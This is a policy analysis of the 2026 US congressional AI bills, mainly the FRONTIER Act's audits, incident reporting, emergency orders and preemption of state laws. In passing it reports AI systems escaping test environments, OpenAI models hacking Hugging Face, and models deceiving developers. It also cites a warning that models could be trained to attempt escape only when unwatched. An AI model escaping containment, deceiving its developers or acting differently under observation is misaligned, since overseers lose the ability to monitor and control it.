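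Trahan defended the block on state laws by saying its deadline would force Congress to review the policy. She also said she expected Congress to keep regulating frontier AI while the block was in effect, though the draft does not require it to. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their power back, which should reassure them. Because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, Bullock feared that blocking them might leave the country with 2026 rules for much more capable models.

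The White House plan, which would permanently bar states from regulating development, leads to the opposite complaint, that the draft's block on state regulation is too short. A company that wants one predictable standard would gain little from a block that expires before the company has finished adapting to the new federal rules. Extending the block would help such a company but strengthen every objection from the states.

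### Polling

Both sides appealed to public opinion but offered little evidence of what people thought about preemption itself. Hendrix cited a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The result doesn't show which level of government people want to regulate it. A person who answered "too little" could support the draft because it adds federal duties or oppose it because it blocks state ones.

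Weingarten and Nelson said that overwhelming majorities consider AI regulation urgent, but they did not name the polls. Trahan said that people in her district "know instinctively it needs to be bipartisan", an impression based on conversations rather than a survey. A useful poll would have to describe both sides of the trade, federal safety rules and a three-year block on state laws. Even then, the answers might depend heavily on whether the question called the result a national standard or a ban on state laws.

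### Why six supporters did not become a majority

The draft's six supporters showed that members of both parties could agree on a text, but they did not win over their parties, and a bill needs 218 votes to be sure of a majority in a full House. Bullock wrote that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." According to ArentFox Schiff, many observers thought soon after the release that the draft was unlikely to get out of committee because of opposition from members of Congress and some in industry.

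Many of the objections could not be met together.

| Part of the draft | One demand | The opposing position |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Remove it (state legislators, Demand Progress) | Extend it to some laws on the use of AI (White House plan) |
| Audits | Add a clear power to act on bad results (Bullock) | The audits are already too aggressive (NetChoice) |
| Federal duties | Make them much stronger (Consumer Federation of America) | Avoid strict requirements on companies (White House) |
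| Length of the block | No pause at all (Massachusetts groups) | No end date (White House plan) |

As a compromise, Bullock proposed blocking only state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and replacing them with federal rules on the same subject. He predicted that most of the AI safety community, and others such as child safety advocates, would then support the draft or become neutral. This is compatible with Steinhauser's principle that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argued that the block was already nearly that narrow, so an amendment making this explicit should have required little concession from that side.

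But the prediction was probably too optimistic about the wider coalition. The Demand Progress signers insisted on federal protections "far stronger" than the state laws they replaced, and the state legislators opposed any preemption of state AI laws. A narrower block would also have given businesses even less relief from rules on using AI, so Republican leaders would have had less reason to accept federal audits and fines.

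Each side also had an alternative to compromise. Republicans who wanted broader preemption could wait for the White House and Blackburn. Democrats could wait for the November elections, since a House majority would let them write their own bill with fewer concessions on state law. Trahan also faced local pressure, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws before she released the text.

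## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan turned its part on frontier AI into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with the same four supporters as in June. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

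The bill is 74 pages, compared with the draft's 269. The sponsors left out the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, along with the higher fines for AI fraud and the study of government pressure on AI platforms. They also dropped several parts of the draft's frontier title, including the whistleblower protections, the $100 million a year for CAISI, and every sunset clause. They rewrote much of the draft's legislative text. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill provides legislative text for one part of the draft, but the draft already had legislative text.

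In support of the bill, Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and described the bill as an imperfect first step that could pass.

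| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier of developers | Over $50 million in revenue in the previous year | No revenue test |
| Higher tiers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending (large), or more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor reviews compliance and adequacy every six months | Yearly compliance audit for both higher tiers; IVO also assesses adequacy for very large developers at least every six months |
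| Published audit results | Only summaries across companies | Summary and redacted report for each company |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential channel, with no schedule | Summary normally every three months |
| Registration | None | Yearly statement from both higher tiers |
| Main federal official | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
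| Money authorized | $100 million a year | None |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Only by enforcing the company's own framework | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to frontier safety |
| Duration | Three years for the block and most federal duties | No end date for either |
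| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

### Two developers under the new thresholds

The draft measured developers by revenue alone, so it missed well-funded labs with few customers. The FRONTIER Act applies its basic duties to anyone who trains or starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. For the higher tiers, it adds a test based on spending on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. Developers would check their status on the first day of each month, using combined figures for the previous 36 months.

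Two hypothetical companies have each trained a frontier model. One is a research lab that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years. The other is a software company that earns $600 million a year but has spent $400 million on AI in the same period.

| | Research lab | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year revenue | $90 million | $1.8 billion |
| Three-year AI spending | $2 billion | $400 million |
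| Status under the June draft | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| Status under the FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Published framework | Newly required | No longer required |
| Outside audit | Newly required, every year | No longer required |
| Model and incident reports | Newly required | Still required |

The lab goes from having no duties to needing a framework, a yearly audit and a registration. The software company loses its two most expensive duties, even though its model may be just as capable as the lab's.

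The Canary Institute, which had criticized the revenue test in its July review of the draft, wrote in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the sponsors had fixed the problem. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says a loophole remains because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. He is right, since a lab with revenue of $15 million a year would total only $45 million over three years and stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $20 billion. King would place a developer in the top tier if it met either test. Congress would need to make the same change to the middle tier to cover a lab that had spent $2 billion but earned almost nothing.

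The new thresholds could also become less useful over time. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but it lets the Under Secretary only raise them, not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the government could not extend the law to those models without a new act of Congress. Both King and the Canary Institute want this changed.

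### Audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act separates the draft's compliance checks from its reviews of whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Every developer in the two higher tiers would hire a competent outside auditor each year to check compliance. The auditor would not need a license, and the bill adopts Illinois's ban on making payment depend on the result. Only very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. King compares the two tasks to grading an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether it answers the question but needs much longer to judge its arguments.

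The Canary Institute estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. Limiting the IVO requirement to them partly addresses NetChoice's complaint about aggressive audits. It also leaves a company that has spent $9 billion on AI without an outside assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate.

The sponsors fixed several other problems with the draft's audits. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so they would not have to find an auditor before any existed. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the year for all five companies, and if nobody obtained a license, the year would never start. An IVO could keep its license when a client's model fell short if it had identified the problem and the client had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would report every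 year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry.

Developers would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of either kind of report within 30 days of receiving it. They could redact information about their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might make up much of a safety report. For IVO reports, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

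The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum standards for companies' frameworks within 180 days, whereas the draft only allowed the Commerce Department to write them. The act drops one of the ten subjects the draft required frameworks to cover, how a company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. The quarterly summaries and the IVO assessments would cover internal use, but the summaries would be confidential. Readers might therefore learn less about this risk from a company's published framework than they would under the draft.

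The 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches New York's and Illinois's. The 72 hours would start when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The list of incidents now includes a model deceiving its developer, under much the same conditions as in California's law.

The sponsors also replaced the failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures on the list with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, so developers would no longer have to report every harmless jailbreak. The change leaves out some serious near misses. If a jailbreak let thousands of users obtain instructions for making a pathogen, but nobody had yet used them, the developer might not have to report it.

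Loss of control still counts even if it causes no harm. The Canary Institute thinks this covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, and wants the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that companies can't dispute it. It also warns that developers facing mandatory reports could reduce the number of escapes by training models not to try, or by accidentally training them to try only when nobody is watching, which would look the same from outside.

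The FRONTIER Act broadens the definition of catastrophic risk in one way and narrows it in another. The definition now includes help with a "cyber weapon", so an attack could count even if a human directed every step, which would probably have excluded it under the draft. But the harm must now come from a single incident, as in the state laws, so losses from many small frauds would no longer add up to a catastrophe.

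### Emergency orders

Critics of the draft, including Bullock and the signers of the Demand Progress letter, had objected that no one could act on an audit that found a model dangerous. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to frontier developers in every tier.

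An order could restrict a model without shutting it down completely. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Secretary could ban its use for biology, limit it to certain customers, or require a particular safeguard before the company released it.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to find only that such a risk exists now, not that a disaster is near. The bill sets no minimum probability. A court would probably expect some urgency because the section is about emergencies, but the definition leaves much to the Secretary's judgment.

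An order would normally start as provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. If the developer requested a hearing on the last possible day, the process could run as follows.

| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
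| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| About 135 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so only a court could give an independent decision.

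A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then in the appeals court there. The judges could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. No court could review a provisional order before there was a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

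The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the decision in court. That delay could be very expensive for a company about to release its main product. The bill limits repeated suspensions by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same conduct. It also requires the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days. Congress could reduce the risk further by letting a court review a provisional order after two weeks.

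Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the federal government could enforce these orders, but state attorneys general could help enforce the reporting and audit duties.

An order would cover fine-tuned versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. If a company had already published a model's weights, an unconnected person who had downloaded a copy could apparently keep running it. Section 8 would therefore be much more useful before a company releases an open model than afterwards.

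Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This addresses Trahan's complaint that the administration was deciding, with no law or process, which models companies could release. A company could sue to stop a restriction imposed in any other way. But if the administration repeated the June export controls on Anthropic's models, it could argue that it was acting on a different ground, such as keeping hacking tools away from foreign users. The company would then have to prove that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

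The Canary Institute points out that the bill does not explain how the Commerce Department would coordinate with the FBI, the Pentagon and CISA if a model were attacking computers. It also found that only IVOs would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent danger, within 72 hours. For developers below the top tier, a warning might reach the Under Secretary in an incident report and go no further. The Secretary would not have to issue an order even after an IVO's warning.

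Without an order, a developer could still reject an IVO's recommendations and release its model. The developer would have to describe its response and get the IVO's opinion of it, but the bill does not punish a developer for leaving a weakness unfixed.

### A narrower block on state law with no end date

Section 9 would block states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, rather than blocking state laws on all AI development. The three areas are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to catastrophic risk, and incident reports. The provision is close to the compromise Bullock had proposed in response to the draft.

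The change would save many of the laws that the draft threatened. California's AB 2013 requires a summary of training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it should survive. A state could also require the developer of a model that screens rental applicants to test it for racial bias. The bill expressly protects state laws on harm to minors from AI and on state governments' purchases of AI, two subjects the draft did not mention. Its exceptions no longer mention common-law remedies, but ordinary negligence suits should still fall under the exception for generally applicable law.

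The word "new" makes the clause's effect on existing state laws unclear. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But all three became law before the bill was introduced, and a state could argue that "new" means obligations it adopts after the federal act. King and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, both describe the clause as covering new state laws or rules. If a court accepted the state's argument, developers would have to follow the federal rules and three state laws on the same subjects, the opposite of what the sponsors promised. Deleting "new" would settle the question in the sponsors' favor.

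The block may also be too wide in its coverage of incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had opposed the draft, warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that courts might apply the block to state laws protecting patients and consumers. The text supports this concern, because the area covering incident reports includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring the incident to be catastrophic or the model to be a frontier model. If a state required developers to report whenever their model's medical advice seriously injured an adult, Section 9 could block that rule, and the federal law would require a report only if the incident also fell into one of its own categories.

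The block is surprisingly narrow in another respect, because none of the three areas clearly covers a state law that directly forbids a dangerous release or requires a developer to be able to shut its models down, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. A state that could no longer make a developer publish its safety tests might therefore still be able to ban the model. Developers would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the Secretary's emergency power, but the clause making that power exclusive mentions only federal officials.

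As in the draft, the block would start on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO a year later, very large developers might not need one until January 2029. ARI expects the market for these auditors to take years to develop. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

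The FRONTIER Act's block would be permanent, unlike the draft's three-year block. The block and the federal duties would both last until Congress changed them, which removes the risk of Congress extending the block while letting the duties expire. But critics' main objection to the duration in June, that even three years was too long, applies more strongly to a permanent block. A permanent term is closer to what the White House wanted.

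The Canary Institute worries that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties, perhaps for violating companies' free speech rights, and leave the block on state laws in place. Nothing in the bill would end the block in that case, and courts usually try to preserve the rest of a statute when they strike down one part. A standard clause telling courts to keep the remaining provisions would make this outcome more likely. To prevent it, the sponsors would need to add a sentence ending the block in any area where the federal duties no longer applied.

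### An office without a budget

A single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules, license IVOs and receive companies' reports. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the president appoints the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, with Senate confirmation.

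The bill authorizes no money and gives the office no special power to hire technical experts. Large developers would pay a fee that covers only the cost of registration. Each year, a company would file a statement naming its main owners and contact people, and it could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current one. Registration would not be a license, because the government would not have to approve the company or its models.

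The office would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules. In that time the Secretary would have to choose an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff, publish proposed rules and consider public comments. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, which already has people who test models. King argues that CAISI can support the new system without running it, and that Congress should fund it separately. That is a reasonable division of work, but the new office would still need money for staff.

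The Canary Institute also criticizes the office's lack of investigative power. The office could not subpoena a company's documents after an incident, and the bill requires a report to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. In aviation, by contrast, one body collects confidential reports and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand evidence. The Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment for very large developers and read the supporting materials, but for other developers the office would depend mostly on what the company chose to explain.

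Dropping the whistleblower section makes this weakness more serious. In June, the Office of Lori Trahan said the draft would turn leading state protections into nationwide standards. ARI now objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois should remain in force, since they fall outside the three blocked areas, but they would not help an engineer in a state without such a law.

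### Responses to the bill

Many AI policy groups that had criticized the draft welcomed the new text. Bullock, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. He still wanted changes and thought it would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation could build expertise quickly and show what companies were doing with their internal models.

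Trahan's office chose these comments, so they are not a representative sample. Fathom, which also praised the bill, had promoted the IVO model for years. But several supporters named flaws in the bill, and Bullock's change of mind is good evidence that the revisions mattered. The consumer group Public Knowledge called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

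King's case for the bill rests partly on competition. He expects companies to avoid slow or incompetent IVOs, and he expects the threat of losing a license to keep IVOs rigorous. Competition would reward speed, but a company that chooses and pays its own IVO may prefer a lenient one. Rigor would therefore depend largely on whether an office with no dedicated budget could identify bad assessments and revoke licenses.

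ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the sponsors with addressing some critical concerns. Besides the problems with preemption and whistleblowers, he objected that developers would still decide first whether to release a dangerous model, by weighing its benefits against its risks. He acknowledged that the government could stop a release, but thought companies had too strong an incentive to go ahead. His objection is strongest for developers below the top tier, because no IVO would check their reasoning.

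The trade group TechNet called the June draft a "constructive starting point" and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a continuation of the discussion. It stressed the need for a federal framework to evaluate national security risks while promoting innovation. Industry groups that mainly want relief from state laws on hiring tools or chatbots would gain even less from the FRONTIER Act than from the draft, because Section 9 leaves nearly all of those laws in place.

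The bill meets some of the objections states raised in June. The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress complained that the draft would override laws on any AI model without replacing them. The preemption in Section 9 comes much closer to matching the federal duties, but the legislators had opposed any preemption of state AI laws, and this one would never expire. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue companies, but only after federal rules are issued, and the bill, like the draft, sets no deadline for those rules. The 26 attorneys general who asked Congress in September for a comprehensive framework on AI development would get one that deals only with catastrophic risk.

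## Prospects in Congress after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have left the two House committees that received it in July. Energy and Commerce had the main responsibility, and the Science Committee would consider the parts within its jurisdiction for a period set by the Speaker. As of September 9, the House had taken no further action, and no member had joined the six original sponsors.

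Subramanyam, one of the six, had hoped for faster progress. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), he was pushing in late August for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The bill as introduced would require developers to report such an escape, while containment rules would presumably require steps to prevent one.

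The markup does not appear to have taken place, and it would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte's office had described the FRONTIER Act as part of a "broader Great American AI Act framework", which left room to introduce the rest of the June draft later, but he and Trahan do not seem to have done so.

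The bill also does not appear to have gained a companion in the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on their own text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that their talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. Meanwhile, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

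Industry opposition does not fully explain the delay. IAPP reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, although the company also said it supported state laws that strengthened AI safety.

### The last weeks of the old Congress

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then lapses. A member of the new Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number, goes back to committee, and has to attract cosponsors again. The FRONTIER Act would lose little by starting over, since it had made little progress.

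Supporters could still try to attach the bill, or just a block on state laws, to legislation that Congress has to pass. In October, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) listed government funding, due by December 11, and the annual defense bill as the main candidates. The law firm expected Republicans to feel more pressure to act before January if they lost either house. Democrats would then have a reason to wait, and Republicans would need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

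Republicans had tried and failed a year earlier to add AI preemption to the annual defense bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the new bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). No attempt to add preemption to it had become public by early December.

The outgoing Congress could still reach a difficult compromise. On December 3 Trump signed a bipartisan law on permits for pipelines, power plants and other construction, which included several priorities of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. But its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said in *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) that members had worked on the subject throughout this Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, was less than five months old,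 and no committee had tried to settle the disputes over several of its clauses.

The president could also pocket-veto a bill passed in the last days of December. He normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if he does neither. But if Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning the bill, it does not become law without his signature, and Congress has no chance to override him.

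### What the Democratic majorities change

Democrats won both houses on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts Democrats ahead 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, which leaves ten House races and one Senate race undecided.

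The table uses those figures and assumes that every Democrat supports an AI bill and every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 256 | None |
| Get past a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

The undecided races could lower these numbers slightly. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. As Revell wrote, Trump "retains veto power over any federal legislation", so Democrats need either his consent or enough Republican votes to override him.

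The majority also chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and markups. Guthrie will lose his chairmanship in January. Democrats usually give the chair to their senior member on the committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been that member on Energy and Commerce. By the same custom, Maria Cantwell would take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz. Judging by her October framework, she would probably start from a stricter text than the FRONTIER Act.

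Any of the six sponsors who return in January can reintroduce the bill. Trahan would be the more natural lead sponsor this time, because a majority member's bill usually has a better chance of a hearing. The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, on which she and Obernolte sit, could take it up first, but they would need the new chair's support.

The sponsors would also need to deal with Lieu's Democratic commission, which rejected the June draft. House Democrats can lose 38 of their own members' votes and still pass a bill without any Republicans. If the commission led more than 38 Democrats to oppose the bill, the sponsors would need Republican votes, and Democratic leaders might not schedule a vote. The commission's June statement was about the draft, so the commission's leaders could support the narrower bill without contradicting themselves. They could also write their own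 bill, which was much less practical when Republicans controlled the floor.

Pressure from outside groups has also changed. Public Knowledge and Encode AI had both praised the FRONTIER Act, but in September they signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others that listed a federal floor among their minimum expectations, which the Act does not meet. It was easier for these groups to support the Act as the best bill available when Republicans controlled both houses than it will be in January.

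### Hearings and election money

Congress may hold hearings before any vote. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with document requests and subpoenas to both agencies and companies. The Commerce Department is an obvious target, since Democrats have already opened an investigation into its approval of AI chip sales to China. WilmerHale also expects questions about how leadership changes have affected the independence of the center formerly called CAISI.

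This could make the FRONTIER Act harder to pass in its present form. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's model in an emergency and appoint the official in charge of AI security without Senate confirmation. Democrats who spend the spring investigating whether politics influenced the department's licensing decisions may not want to give it those powers. Requiring Senate confirmation or moving some of the work to a more independent body would partly answer their objection.

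Hearings on AI developers could help the bill. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterward, and warns companies to keep their voluntary commitments consistent with what they tell Congress. If the audits promised under the White House accord prove inadequate, a committee could cite them as evidence that a binding rule is needed.

Members will also remember how AI-focused political groups did in the elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups wanting lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups wanting more protection from AI spent $44.4 million. Two of the groups wanting more protection opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Leading the Future, a group in the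 lighter-regulation camp, wants one federal law to preempt state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Hashim, it lost the only competitive race it entered.

Hashim concludes that members will be less afraid of the industry's money. That is plausible, though the effect of the advertising is hard to separate from the national swing in an election this lopsided. The evidence on voters is also mixed. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, while Hashim thinks AI decided few races outside some local ones. Both can be right, since a voter can care about AI without changing her vote. The poll also combined AI with data centers. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, but someone who objects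 to a data center's effect on her electricity bill may have no opinion on who should audit a frontier model.

### A stronger bill early in 2027

Hashim predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act. He expects it to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He thinks the Democrats, with their large majorities, will have less need to compromise, and that Republicans who blame Trump for their losses will be more willing to defy him.

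The votes in Congress look attainable, and five Republican votes are a realistic goal. Two of the three senators negotiating in September were Republicans, and the group's plan already included a power to block unsafe models. Hawley, a Republican, was working with a Democrat to get a vote on a bill. However, a senator who accepts a federal power to stop a dangerous model may still insist on overriding state laws in return.

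Trump's signature would be harder to get. His administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements to mandatory licensing. Hashim argues that the defeat may lead Trump to replace his advisers, that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president, and that growing public concern could persuade Trump to sign something he would have refused a year ago. Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain. Two of these three reasons depend on how Trump reacts to losing, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

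The timing also looks optimistic. The new chairs have to organize their committees, and the Senate negotiators had not published a text when their talks stalled. A bill that required approval before a model's release would need more work than the FRONTIER Act, because Congress would have to decide which models need approval, which tests they must pass, and who would run the tests.

### The FRONTIER Act with preemption as the price

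Obernolte and Trahan could instead reintroduce their bill with changes and present it as a compromise. To become law, it would need Democratic leaders to accept some block on state laws, at least five Republican senators to vote for it, and the president to sign a bill that mandates audits.

The main thing the Democrats can offer Trump is preemption of state AI laws, which he cannot get by executive order. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans for preemption, and broad preemption like that in the White House's March plan now has little chance. Proskauer noted that in the spring some of the administration's advisers had been "cautiously optimistic" about a bipartisan deal based on that plan by the end of the year. Narrow preemption may be the most the White House can get before Trump leaves office.

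Narrower preemption would please Democrats but give the president less reason to sign, which is a problem for Hashim's forecast. The FRONTIER Act's block on state laws already offers most businesses little relief. The sponsors could make a deal easier by restoring an end date for the block or delaying its start until the federal duties are in force. Either change would answer a complaint from the states and keep the single national standard that frontier developers want.

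### Attaching the bill to must-pass legislation

Democrats could also copy the tactic that Republicans tried in 2025 and put AI rules in a spending or defense bill. Franzen lists spending negotiations among the new majority's main powers. Trump would find it harder to veto a few pages on frontier AI if the veto also rejected the military's budget authority or shut down part of the government.

If the rules were attached to the defense bill, they might not become law until December 2027, because that bill usually passes near the end of the year. The committees that control such bills would also have to agree to include a disputed subject, and Republican senators could still block the whole package. This method would suit a short text on incident reports and audits better than a new system for approving models. It could also work for the compromise that Obernolte and Trahan want, if members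 of both parties had already agreed on the terms in committee.

### State laws during the wait

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the elections could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The timing supports this, since New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets. By then, developers will have paid much of the cost of complying, and the states will have staff whose jobs depend on the laws.

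Delay could matter even more if Trahan and Obernolte reintroduce their block on "new" state obligations, because it might leave earlier state laws in force. A state legislature that wants its own rules on catastrophic risk would then have a reason to pass them before Congress acts.
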